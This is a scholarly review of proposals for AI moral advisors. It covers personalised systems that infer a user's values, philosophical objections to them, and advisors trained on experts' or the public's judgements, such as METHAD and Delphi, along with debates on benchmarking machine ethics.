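iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics) is a hypothetical system that learns from material the user chooses. This might include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. She could add recordings of her speech and data about her behaviour, such as which links she clicks. With her permission, iSAGE could also draw on her email, bank records and fitness tracker to keep its information about her up to date.

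Developers would then fine-tune an LLM on this material, which means training an existing model further so that its replies reflect the patterns in those texts. The model could run on the user's own computer to protect her privacy.

Some of iSAGE's output is meant to give users self-knowledge. iSAGE might tell Mara that people who have made choices like hers tend to put loyalty above legality, and would therefore probably speak to the colleague before reporting him. It would also give its confidence level and the evidence it used. Mara could reject the description, but Giubilini and colleagues think she would learn something about herself by working out why it was wrong.

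iSAGE could also compare what a user says with what she does. In one of their examples, a woman called Alex cares deeply about her family, but her new job involves long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE notices that her visits home are getting further apart. It suggests video calls before her next trips, and points out that career and success have come to matter more to her over the past year. Alex might not have noticed this herself, since people tend to remember their own choices in a flattering light.

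The other kind of output is meant to help with self-creation, which means deciding what sort of person to become. iSAGE could forecast how Alex's character might develop if she stays in the job, and she could consider whether she wants that. It could also draw on a model based on a philosopher or someone else she admires, though the advice would then rest partly on another person's values.

Giubilini and colleagues admit that the proposal is only theoretical. They cite evidence that LLMs can model people's preferences, including a study in which a model's judgments of users' preferences were over 80% accurate when its confidence was high. But when they wrote, nobody had tested whether such models could give personalised moral guidance. The questions they leave open include which records best reveal a person's values, how much data the model would need, and how users would react to its output.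 An environmentalist who learns that she has fallen far short of her ideals might give up on them. A prediction about her character could also come true because she believed it.

### Tests of whether software can infer values

Researchers have since built systems that do part of this job. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a web application that analyses a person's chat histories from services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It splits each history into conversations, and an LLM rates each conversation for ten values from a standard psychological theory, including achievement, tradition and benevolence. The LLM can also record that a conversation contains no evidence about a value. In early trials without that option, it tended to give low scores to values nobody had discussed. The application then combines the ratings into a separate profile for each of the person's relationships.

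Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs. Using only the value profiles, a classifier matched new conversations to the right relationship with twice the odds of a random guess. For someone with four chats, that would mean about 40% accuracy instead of 25%. Before seeing any results, participants also reported how the values they expressed differed between relationships, and their reports agreed with the system's findings more often than chance. The profiles therefore seem to reflect real differences between relationships, but fairly weakly.

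These results also raise a problem for iSAGE. If Mara defers to her mother but argues with her colleagues, a single model of her values has to average the two patterns or choose one. Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the rest. Mara might value honesty equally in both relationships but find it harder with her mother, and her messages may not show that.

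In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with a friendly chatbot for about a month. An LLM then used the chats to answer questions as each participant would, including questions they had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" On these personal questions, participants rated its answers 4.83 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Answers from a persona with the opposite values averaged 2.27. However, answers from a persona based only on the participant's scores from a 57-item values questionnaire averaged 4.62, so a month of conversation produced only slightly higher ratings than the questionnaire.

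By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet 15 preferred a chart of their values based on their own questionnaire answers to one the LLM had inferred. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, what the model inferred about her would be based only on her job.

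The participants' preference for their own charts doesn't prove that the model was wrong. An advisor that reveals values people can't state must sometimes contradict what they say about themselves. Its claims are also hardest to check in these cases, because the user can't confirm them by introspection and the advisor has already used her past behaviour as evidence.

An advisor could try to predict what its user will do next. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests this by giving a model 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney and having it predict 20 more. Even perfect predictions would show only that the model had found the pattern in the person's choices, and that pattern might include prejudices the person would disown.

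The same gap between behaviour and values affects Mind Mapper, a smartwatch system from the MIT Media Lab (2026). It analyses how people speak over 6 to 12 days and describes their habits, such as withdrawing when faced with conflict. Participants rated the descriptions 86% accurate. But someone who withdraws from conflict may value peace, or she may be afraid and wish she were braver. An advisor has to determine which is true before it can help her live by her values.

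### The anchoring problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this kind of difficulty the anchoring problem. People's conduct, stated values and aspirations can conflict, and each can change. The advisor can "drop anchor" by keeping the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting her current values or aspirations.

Suppose Mara has told her advisor that animal welfare matters most to her. Her receipts show that she buys chicken most weeks, and she has eaten meat every time a friend has cooked it. She has written in her diary that she wants to become a kinder person. She is now staying with a family abroad who have made lamb for dinner, and she asks the advisor whether she should eat it.

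If the advisor follows the values Mara has shown, it will tell her to eat the lamb. Whenever her concern for animals has conflicted with enjoying a meal or pleasing a host, she has chosen the meal or the host, so the advisor infers that she cares about those more. This advice is of little use to her, since she would probably have eaten the lamb anyway. It also assumes that her conduct reveals her priorities, when she may only find them hard to live by.

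Her stated values lead to the opposite answer. She put animal welfare first and made no exception for meals as a guest, so the advisor will tell her to thank her hosts and eat only the vegetables. But she may have been thinking about shopping when she set that priority, and may see no point in refusing an animal that someone has already killed and cooked.

The advice that follows from Mara's aspiration depends on whom she wants to be kinder to. If she meant animals, she should decline. If she meant the people around her, she should perhaps eat what they have made, and tell her next hosts in advance that she would rather not have meat. The advisor can't derive an answer without more detail about the person she hopes to become, and she may not have thought it through that far.

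Lang's solution begins with two models of the user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be. The advisor gives the advice it predicts will bring her closest to the second. Lang doesn't think the advisor has to choose between the models, because it uses the first as a starting point and the second as a goal. Aspirations can also include a pace. Someone who wants to lose 20 pounds by Christmas doesn't necessarily want to lose them in a month by any means available, and Mara may want to give up meat gradually.

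This helps only if the person's aspiration is clear, and Lang gives several reasons why it may not be. An aspiration can be vague, like Mara's wish to be kinder. It can be romanticised or contradictory, as when someone wants to be completely honest and never to hurt anyone's feelings. It can also change once someone starts to pursue it. Mara might volunteer at an animal shelter and find that she cares less about the work than she expected, or a major event such as the birth of a child might change what she cares about altogether.

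The hardest cases arise when the user rejects the model of her aspirations. Imagine that the advisor reminds Mara of her wish to stop eating meat, and she replies that this isn't what she wants. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The advisor has misunderstood her, and she never had this aspiration.
- She did have it, but her values have genuinely changed.
- She still has it, but she is denying it because she finds it hard to live up to, or because she doesn't know herself well.

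If she says "I never wanted that", the first explanation is more likely, while "I don't want that any more" suggests the second. But someone who is making excuses could say either. Giubilini and Savulescu's utilitarian, who modified his principle when his advisor told him to give away half his income, may also have been making excuses. He may have decided on reflection that morality does not require so much, or he may have moved from "I find this too hard" to "this asks too much" because that sounds better. An advisor that always accepts the user's word will help her excuse herself, but one that never accepts it will hold her to values she has outgrown.

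### Co-reasoning

Lang proposes that the advisor and user work out together which explanation is correct, a process he calls co-reasoning. The advisor compares large amounts of data about the user's past, and she adds what she knows from introspection and from her life away from the software.

The advisor starts by assuming that people keep their values unless something has changed. If Mara says she no longer cares about eating meat, it might ask whether she ever thought it was wrong, and how she felt when it suggested that she decline the lamb. It could ask whether she has achieved other goals that once seemed too demanding, and what is different this time. It would expect a fuller explanation for a large, sudden change than for a small one. Mara has to prove that she really holds her new values, but not that they are good. The advisor must give reasons whenever it doubts her. It can't overrule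 her decision, but it can refuse to change its model of her until it has enough evidence.

To explain what the advisor should look for, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will, which distinguishes two kinds of conflict between values. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert only because she lacks time for both. The conflict between Mara's vegetarian ideals and her appetite is different, because by her ideals the taste of lamb shouldn't count at all. In Callard's view, Mara can't resolve this conflict by weighing one side against the other. She has a dominant outlook, which she endorses on reflection, and a subordinate one, which still moves her. She shows weakness of will when she acts on the subordinate one.

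Lang recommends that the advisor support the dominant outlook by default but leave it open to challenge. If Mara feels that she has betrayed herself by eating the lamb, this is some evidence of weakness of will. If her old ideal now seems foreign to her, her values have probably changed.

These signs can mislead, as Lang recognises when he mentions Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong and feels guilty. An advisor that took his guilt as a sign of weakness would encourage him to turn Jim in. Guilt often persists after people have changed their minds, for instance when they leave a strict religion, so it seems a poor guide to their current values.

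Another weakness is that co-reasoning favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Mara might have stopped caring about something without being able to say why. Lang says the advisor should leave its models unchanged when the evidence is unclear, but then its advice will still follow her old values. He acknowledges that people with little insight into themselves, or little capacity for long discussions, may need a different design. He also expects a lot of the technology, since the advisor would have to be competent in every area of philosophy.

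The method does answer one objection to personalisation. Matthieu Queloz, a philosopher whom Lang quotes, objected that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". When Mara asks what kind of person to be, a forecast based on her past doesn't answer her question, because she could decide to change. Lang agrees that she has to make this decision herself, but replies that an advisor can help her examine it without making it for her. The objection still seems to apply to iSAGE whenever it gives users a prediction of what someone with their history would do.

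Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues that truth is "asystematic", which counts against personalised advisors and also limits general ones. If moral truths don't fit together into a consistent system, software can't reliably extend a person's past judgements to new cases. Leuenberger (2025) also opposes personalisation, in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*.

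### What a fully informed self would want

According to Lang, his advisor would give Mara the advice it predicts she would give herself if she were more like the person she wishes she were, and would never tell her what is right. Its advice is therefore conditional, like that of a stated-values advisor, but it depends on the values of an imagined version of Mara instead of the ones she entered.

This resembles Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person. In two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, Railton argued that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the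 actual Lonnie to want water or another clear drink, so a clear drink would be good for him.

The informed self has to advise the actual person, because the two may need different things. A Mara who knew everything would not need a French course, but she might still want the actual Mara to take one.

Railton's theory is a developed form of subjectivism about a person's good, but it doesn't imply that morality also depends on that person's attitudes. In his separate account of morality, rightness depends on everyone's interests, considered impartially. Even if an advisor knew exactly what a fully informed Mara would want for her actual self, it would need a further argument to show that she was morally permitted to eat the lamb.

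Lang's imagined self also differs from Railton's, because it doesn't have to be well informed. Mara may dream of keeping hens because she pictures a sunny yard and has never thought about foxes, illness or what to do with the male chicks. A fully informed Mara might want something else. Lang's advisor would correct the dream only if it came up in their conversations.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the mid-1990s that there may be no single informed self to consult. A person may have to live a life to know what it is like, and experiencing some lives requires not knowing what others are like. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community experiences its way of life as she does partly because she has never seriously considered leaving. A person who had also lived as a city lawyer could not experience it the same way. If the informed self tried each life in turn, the earlier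 ones would affect how she saw the later ones, so a different order might leave her with different preferences. If she forgot each life before starting the next and then remembered them all at once, it is unclear why her reaction to that strange experience should settle what is good for the original person.

Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one may know the same facts about mountaineering but respond very differently. To appreciate every possible life fully, Mara's informed self might need traits that don't fit together in one personality. It might also be so unlike her that she would have no reason to accept its advice.

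These objections are serious for a theory that defines a person's good by what one complete, fully informed self would want. An advisor often doesn't need to know everything that self would want. It might only need to find out whether Mara would still order chicken if she knew how the birds lived. If she would stop regardless of which facts she learned first, the advisor can tell her so with some confidence. But for larger choices, such as whether to have children or join a religious order, different experiences could lead her to want different things. The advisor would then have to choose which of these possible selves to base its advice on, and more data about her past might not help.

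Giubilini and colleagues don't discuss Railton, Rosati or Sobel. Lang cites Sobel on whether utilitarianism demands too much, not on fully informed selves. Lang's worry that a person's aspirations may be incoherent resembles Rosati and Sobel's objection, but in his design the user can at least say that the model is wrong about her. Nobody can consult Railton's informed self, because it is hypothetical.

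### Personalisation and power

Queloz (2025) also criticises Lang's proposal on political grounds in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, applying the "liberalism of fear". This view, associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar, holds that liberal societies should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. With personalised advisors, the evil to prevent is that those with more power use the advisors to manipulate users.

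Queloz doubts that co-reasoning would protect users, because the user and the advisor are so unequal. If Mara said she no longer held some value, the advisor could reply that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. She would find that hard to argue with, even if the advisor were wrong.

His other criticism is that personalisation can lead people to treat injustice as a matter of private self-improvement. Giubilini and colleagues' example of Alex illustrates this, although they didn't intend it to. Her job takes her away from her family, and iSAGE suggests video calls. It treats the long hours as a fixed part of her life and the missed visits as a gap between her conduct and her values. If the firm overworks all its staff, Alex and her colleagues might do better to complain together. Giubilini and colleagues mention a similar objection, that iSAGE might make individuals responsible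 for moral improvement and distract them from changes society needs to make, but they leave it for further discussion.

Queloz proposes three constraints on personalised advisors:

- Preventing domination should take priority over helping users fulfil their aspirations.
- The public should be able to contest the norms by which the advisors operate.
- The advisors should recognise civic burdens that can't be personalised, which presumably means duties that people have as citizens whatever their own aspirations.

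Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a properly designed advisor would take in information only from its user, so third parties could not influence it directly. Designers would still have to build in some assumptions, for example about logic and how values change, and he suggests telling users what these are. He admits it would be difficult to check whether companies and governments had followed the design.

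That admission concedes a good deal, since Queloz was worried about companies and governments that don't follow it. Even an honest advisor would start from an LLM that a company had already trained. The model that Yun and colleagues tested overestimated self-direction even though no one had tried to manipulate the participants.

Lang addresses the inequality between advisor and user by arguing that people should find strong evidence hard to resist. If 30 of Mara's closest friends and relatives agreed that she was acting out of character, or if her own diaries showed it, she ought to take that seriously. The comparison is partly fair, but 30 people can notice different things and correct each other's mistakes. The advisor's 132 occasions all depend on one model's interpretation of her records, so the same error, such as mistaking her politeness for agreement, could affect all of them.

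Lang also denies that personalisation makes people less political. A user who cares about injustice could use co-reasoning to understand it better, while someone who seeks only inner peace might treat oppression as a psychological obstacle. He attributes both outcomes to the user's values, not to personalisation.

He accepts the first of Queloz's constraints and supports the second, with some reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. But he thinks an advisor that pushed civic commitments on its users would no longer be personalised. This is consistent with his definition, but it leaves Alex without help. She has never thought of her working hours as a political matter, so she has no civic aspiration for the advisor to support. A co-reasoning advisor could at least ask her whether her colleagues have the same problem.

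## Advisors that answer from a standard outside the user

An advisor with an outside standard could tell Alex that her firm treats its staff unfairly, even if she had never thought about her hours that way. Its designers need a source for the standard. Some philosophers hope that a machine could detect moral facts or argue from established moral theories. The systems researchers have built mostly rely on other people's moral judgements.

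### The moral microscope

The most openly realist source would be Frank and Klincewicz's "moral microscope", which people could use to test moral hypotheses much as biologists test hypotheses about an infection. Frank and Klincewicz leave open whether the device would tell users if a particular act is permissible or help philosophers decide between whole theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

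What the device would measure depends on the kind of realism its designers accept. Many naturalists think that moral properties, being natural, have effects. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Frank and Klincewicz cite, argued that moral facts help explain events. For example, the injustice of slavery helps explain why people came to oppose it. If he is right, unfairness at Alex's firm might show up in resignations, sick leave and complaints, and software with access to the personnel files could find a pattern that no single manager would notice. The device might also avoid scope insensitivity, the tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows.

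But the files would not settle whether the firm is unfair, because people resign when they believe their employer treats them unfairly, whether or not they are right. Sturgeon was replying to Gilbert Harman, who thought that people's beliefs and upbringing explain everything that moral facts are supposed to explain. The designers would also have to decide which natural property to measure. A utilitarian who identifies rightness with producing the most wellbeing would build a device that measures wellbeing, and a naturalist with a different theory would build one that measures something else. Neither device could show which designer had picked the right property.

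Non-naturalists believe that moral facts exist but are not natural facts. They usually think that moral facts have no effects of their own, so no sensor could respond to them. They also usually think that people learn basic moral truths by reflection, somewhat as they learn basic truths of mathematics. A machine that learned moral truths this way would resemble a theorem-proving program more than a microscope. Someone would have to give it moral axioms, or it would need the ability to recognise true ones, and nobody knows how to build or test that ability.

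Most non-naturalists accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect, such as how much pain they cause. Software could therefore learn about wrongness indirectly, from the natural features that go together with it, but it would need cases that someone had already classified as right or wrong.

Frank and Klincewicz think the fully realist project is far beyond what engineers can do, and find it more plausible to simulate how people make moral judgements. They suggest that the easiest version to build would combine three views: that there are no mind-independent moral facts, that moral judgements are beliefs (which a program can store as sentences), and that someone can make a moral judgement without feeling any motivation to act on it. Few philosophers hold all three. The closest match is fictionalism, whose supporters think moral claims are false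 but people should keep making them because the practice is useful. Frank and Klincewicz acknowledge that a view isn't true just because it is easy to implement.

### Moral superiors and moral theories

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who wanted humanity to hand the planet over to machines, blamed evolution for much of the harm people do. He thought humans had inherited dispositions to abuse and prejudice along with their capacity for morality, and that engineers could build machines that had this capacity but not the harmful dispositions.

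Even if he was right, removing bad dispositions would help a machine that acts more than one that advises. A machine with no racial prejudice would probably give better advice about whom to hire. But unprejudiced and kind people still disagree about abortion and eating meat, so removing bad dispositions would not show who is right.

In 2016, Klincewicz proposed a reasoning engine that would give users arguments based on established moral theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism. If Mara asked about her colleague's taxi claims, it might argue from utilitarianism that his losing his job would do more harm than the missing £300. It might also argue from Kant's ethics that she could not want everyone to conceal a friend's fraud. Klincewicz hoped that people would listen to arguments from a machine that they would dismiss from another person. He hoped this partly because people tend to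 trust automated systems, sometimes more than they should, but that trust would make the engine more persuasive without improving its arguments.

The engine needs premises, even though it does not need to detect anything, and the theories disagree about what those premises should be. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, review the main candidates. A program that only minimised long-run suffering might recommend killing everyone, since the dead do not suffer. Kant seems to have thought it wrong to lie even to save a friend from an assassin, a view most people reject. Other philosophers list several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and allow one duty to override another. These lists are more plausible, but a program needs some way to work out which duty takes priority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest difficulty is justifying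 one set of principles over its rivals, and they propose to avoid it by starting from what people already think.

### The kidney-allocation method

Sinnott-Armstrong, Skorburg and their team take their main example from a transplant surgeon who told them about being woken at three in the morning. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, he had no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. The team wants to give such a surgeon a program that predicts what he would decide under better conditions.

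They take their inspiration from Firth's ideal observer, but they require the observer only to be informed, rational and impartial. They chose these three traits because ignorance, confusion and bias are common causes of moral mistakes. The method has six steps:

1. The researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
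2. They clarify vague answers, remove duplicates, and add features that philosophers have considered relevant.
3. They show the edited list to new participants, who can add or reject features. This sorts the features into those that people see as relevant, irrelevant or controversial.
4. They make up pairs of patients whose relevant features conflict. One patient might be younger, for example, while the other has waited longer. Participants choose between the two or flip a coin.
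5. Machine-learning software builds a model that predicts each participant's choices, and the researchers test it on new pairs.
6. They adjust the model so that it predicts what the participant would choose if she were not ignorant, confused or biased.

In the team's early surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should make no difference. Almost all said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should count. They disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of people who depend on the patient.

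The fourth step is necessary because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The coin is also useful because a participant who flips it probably sees no important difference between the patients. However, the number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers can show each person only a small selection.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's correction for ignorance follows US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's argument in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. In an invented example, a participant prefers a non-drinker to a heavy drinker in 80% of pairs, but in only 55% once she learns that drinking did not cause the disease. If she agrees that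 this information is relevant, the model should use the second figure.

To test whether a participant is confused, the researchers would vary how much she has to consider at once. If she gives a lot of weight to age when she compares patients on nine features, but very little when she compares them on three, the longer list may have overwhelmed her. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context. For example, having five children may count in a patient's favour until the participant reads that the patient has abused them.

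To correct for bias, the researchers would first leave features such as race out of the descriptions. This does not remove indirect bias, because a postcode can indicate someone's race or income. They would therefore also check whether the model gives black and white patients who are otherwise alike the same chance of a kidney, and correct it if it does not. This check requires data about race, although the model must not use race to choose between patients.

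Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all these corrections when they wrote. Their claim that the program would approximate an ideal observer instead of an ordinary participant depends mostly on the sixth step, which was a research plan.

A surgeon could use a model trained on his own choices in hundreds of conflicts. If its output matched his decision at three in the morning, he could be more confident. If not, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague. Used this way, the model is a kind of personalised advisor. But researchers could also combine many people's models into one for a whole hospital or country, and a surgeon who consulted it would be using an outside standard. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the general method "artificial improved democracy".

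### Learning from ethicists

Other researchers have taken their standard from experts. In 2006, the philosopher Susan Anderson, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, and Chris Armen described their program for one type of dilemma. A patient refuses a treatment that would help, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

They described each case by how far each option satisfied or violated the three duties of respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Ethicists supplied the right answer for a handful of cases. The program then used inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that fits a set of examples. Roughly, the rule was that the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or badly fail to help the patient.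 A later version also covered reminding patients to take their medication.

Anyone can read this rule and argue with it, but it applies to very few situations. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, tried to cover many more. They based their advisor, METHAD, on three of the four principles of medical ethics. They left out justice because ethicists and national health systems disagree about how to distribute care fairly. A doctor or patient enters 20 facts, including how the treatment is likely to affect the length and quality of the patient's life, whether the patient is capable of deciding, and how clearly any written instructions apply.

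METHAD combines these facts in a "fuzzy cognitive map", a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Unlike the nodes of a typical neural network, each one has a meaning that people can read, such as "autonomy". Each node adds up its inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

value of a node = S(weight 1 × input 1 + weight 2 × input 2 + …)

Here S is an S-shaped function. Suppose two facts feed into the autonomy node: the patient is an adult, and she is fully capable of deciding. Both have the value 1, and their weights, invented for this example, are 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 1.3, which the logistic function, a common S-shaped function, turns into about 0.79. The node passes this value to the nodes it influences, and the software repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. The final node gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the treatment)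 and 1 (strongly in favour).

A genetic algorithm fitted the weights to 69 cases from the medical ethics literature. Where the source did not suggest an answer, the team's ethicists decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely say. The algorithm started with random sets of weights, kept the sets whose results were closest to these answers, combined them, made occasional random changes, and repeated the process.

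Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits of the data. Its recommendations agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. These are rough estimates, since each test set had only 23 of the 69 cases. The measure is also crude because any output of at least 0.5 counts as approval. For example, an output of 0.55 agrees with an answer of 1, while an output of 0.45 disagrees with an answer of 0.6.

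METHAD had particular trouble with competent patients who refuse very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. Its outputs were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers, so it favoured treating people against their will much too strongly. Many of the training cases paired a large medical benefit with treatment, and the algorithm had not learned that a patient's refusal can outweigh the benefit. Because the team already knew what the answer should be, they could reduce the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive.

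Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, think that training an advisor on ethicists' verdicts limits how accurate it can become. They compare it with software that detects lung cancer. Some of the scans used to train that software show cancers that radiologists missed and doctors later confirmed, so the software can learn to spot signs that radiologists overlook. Ethics cases have no such later confirmation. METHAD learned from ethicists' verdicts alone, so at best it could match an ethics committee, which would still be useful when there is no time to convene one.

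They also doubt that patterns from easy cases will extend to hard ones. It is fairly clear that surgeons should put an unconscious adult through a painful operation that will probably save her life. It is much less clear whether doctors should give a child three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. The public dispute over the treatment of Charlie Gard, a British baby, raised this kind of question. An advisor that learned from the first case how to weigh pain against survival might apply the same weighting to the second, where people disagree about whether it still holds.

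METHAD may be more useful for showing why people disagree. Because its weights are visible, a committee that rejects its advice can explain to the patient which principle it would weigh differently. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also suggest training such systems on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases, then using them to seek a reflective equilibrium for a whole population.

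### Delphi and what followed

The best-known large-scale attempt to learn from ordinary people's moral judgements was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Its developers trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements, many of them from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Members of the public could describe any act and receive a verdict. Users soon found that rewording a description could reverse the verdict, and that Delphi would rate terrible acts as acceptable if the description added that the acts would make everybody happy.

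Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. A 2023 successor, ClarifyDelphi, was designed to ask for missing details before giving a verdict. Since then, research has moved to general-purpose LLMs. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reports that in several studies people rated LLMs' moral reasoning at least as highly as human reasoning in particular settings. Such ratings are stronger evidence that readers found the reasoning convincing than that it was correct.

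### Evidence of moral facts, or the standard itself

Suppose a survey shows that 80% of people think Mara should report her colleague. A realist can treat this as evidence about a moral fact that the majority may have got wrong. A relativist can say that the judgements of Mara's community are the standard, so the majority has no further fact to get wrong. A subjectivist of Firth's kind would want to idealise the judgements first. An error theorist could not use the survey in any of these ways.

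Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the weaker claim that ideal observers' disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong. They say such observers might sometimes be mistaken, and that their own program is not meant to tell people what is really moral. People with different metaethical views can therefore use the same program.

If pooled judgement is evidence, its quality depends on the people who supply it, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes the result worse. A widespread prejudice can push people's accuracy below 50%, and it also makes their mistakes less independent, because they make the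 same ones.

Suppose most people in a town think immigrants should wait longer for a kidney than everyone else. A realist can say that the town is wrong and that an advisor trained on its views will repeat the mistake. A relativist who takes the town's actual judgements as the standard has to say that the advice is correct there and that a local doctor who objects is mistaken. That is hard to accept, since it would mean that early opponents of slavery were wrong until enough people agreed with them.

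Idealising the judgements sometimes helps. The townspeople might change their minds if they learned that immigrants pay for the hospital through their taxes. Or they might say that nationality should not matter but still let it affect their choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method could correct both errors by the town's own standards, which is why they say they are not imposing anything on people from outside.

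It would fail if the townspeople openly listed nationality as a relevant feature even when they knew all the facts. Nothing in the survey would then count as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg remark in passing that researchers could exclude features such as race "on other grounds" as well. But those grounds would have to include a moral standard from outside the survey.

A realist designer would face much the same practical difficulty. She can say that the majority may be wrong, but she has to rely on her own moral judgement or somebody else's to decide when it is. An anti-realist designer can also overrule the town, because she can reject its values and act on hers. The realist can claim that overruling the town corrects a mistake about the facts, while an expressivist would be expressing her opposition to the town's policy.

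### How anyone could check the advice

AI researchers usually test a system with a benchmark, a set of problems with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can build a benchmark that measures whether a system's decisions are ethical.

Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A developer could score a car's software by how often it makes the same choices as the players, but the score would measure agreement with the players' opinions. Concluding that the car ought to act as most players prefer would mean inferring what ought to happen from what people think. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas make especially bad test questions. Philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories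 and intuitions, so they have no agreed answers.

The developer would have to assume that there are moral facts and that the answer key records them to treat the score as a measure of ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni object that researchers take moral realism for granted when philosophers still dispute it, though they do not claim that it is false. They also worry that a company could use a high score to advertise its product as ethical.

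In the 2025 version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni consider the reply that developers might be able to benchmark morality even if there are no moral facts, just as they can train software to tell unicorns from horses even though there are no unicorns. LaCroix and Luccioni think the analogy fails because the pictures of unicorns are real, and the software only has to classify the pictures.

Their argument probably ties benchmarks too closely to realism. On many anti-realist views, some moral claims are true. If rightness depended on a group's conventions, for example, a survey of those conventions could provide a correct answer key. And if realism is true, researchers still need a way to find out what the moral facts are before they can write the key. A benchmark needs answers that people have good reason to accept, and neither realists nor anti-realists have such answers for controversial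 questions.

Almost everyone agrees on the answers to easy moral questions. They agree, for example, that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, whatever they think makes it wrong. An advisor that gets such cases wrong is clearly faulty, so testing advisors on them can be a good way to expose bad ones. But a perfect score on easy cases is much weaker evidence that an advisor will handle hard cases well.

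LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that even if there is an agreed answer key, no set of test cases can represent the endless rare situations in the world. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, whereas a system that makes moral decisions could do serious harm. This is a good reason not to treat any score as a guarantee, but scores still have some value. Hospitals also test doctors on a limited range of cases, though doctors usually have colleagues who can question an odd decision.

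Most researchers still compare models' verdicts with reference answers. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of LLMs. In 52 of them, researchers compared the verdicts with a "ground truth", such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. In 28 they checked whether models judged similar cases consistently, and in just 10 they asked whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference answer.

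Snoswell and colleagues think that researchers should give up on ground truth outside extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so researchers have to combine their answers, and different ways of combining them give different results. The combined answer can also be inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that a patient should get priority if and only if her need is urgent and she did not cause her own illness. One thinks she meets both conditions, another thinks she meets only the first, and the third thinks she meets only the second. The majority then holds that she meets each condition but should not get priority, which contradicts the rule they all accept.

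| | Is her need urgent? | Is she blameless? | Should she get priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that the patient meets both conditions yet should not get priority. A model trained to match the majority on every question would learn to give contradictory answers.

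Snoswell and colleagues instead propose testing whether a model is reasonable, in a sense they adapt from John Rawls. A reasonable advisor gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Users could then predict its behaviour and take precautions, even if they disagreed with some of its advice.

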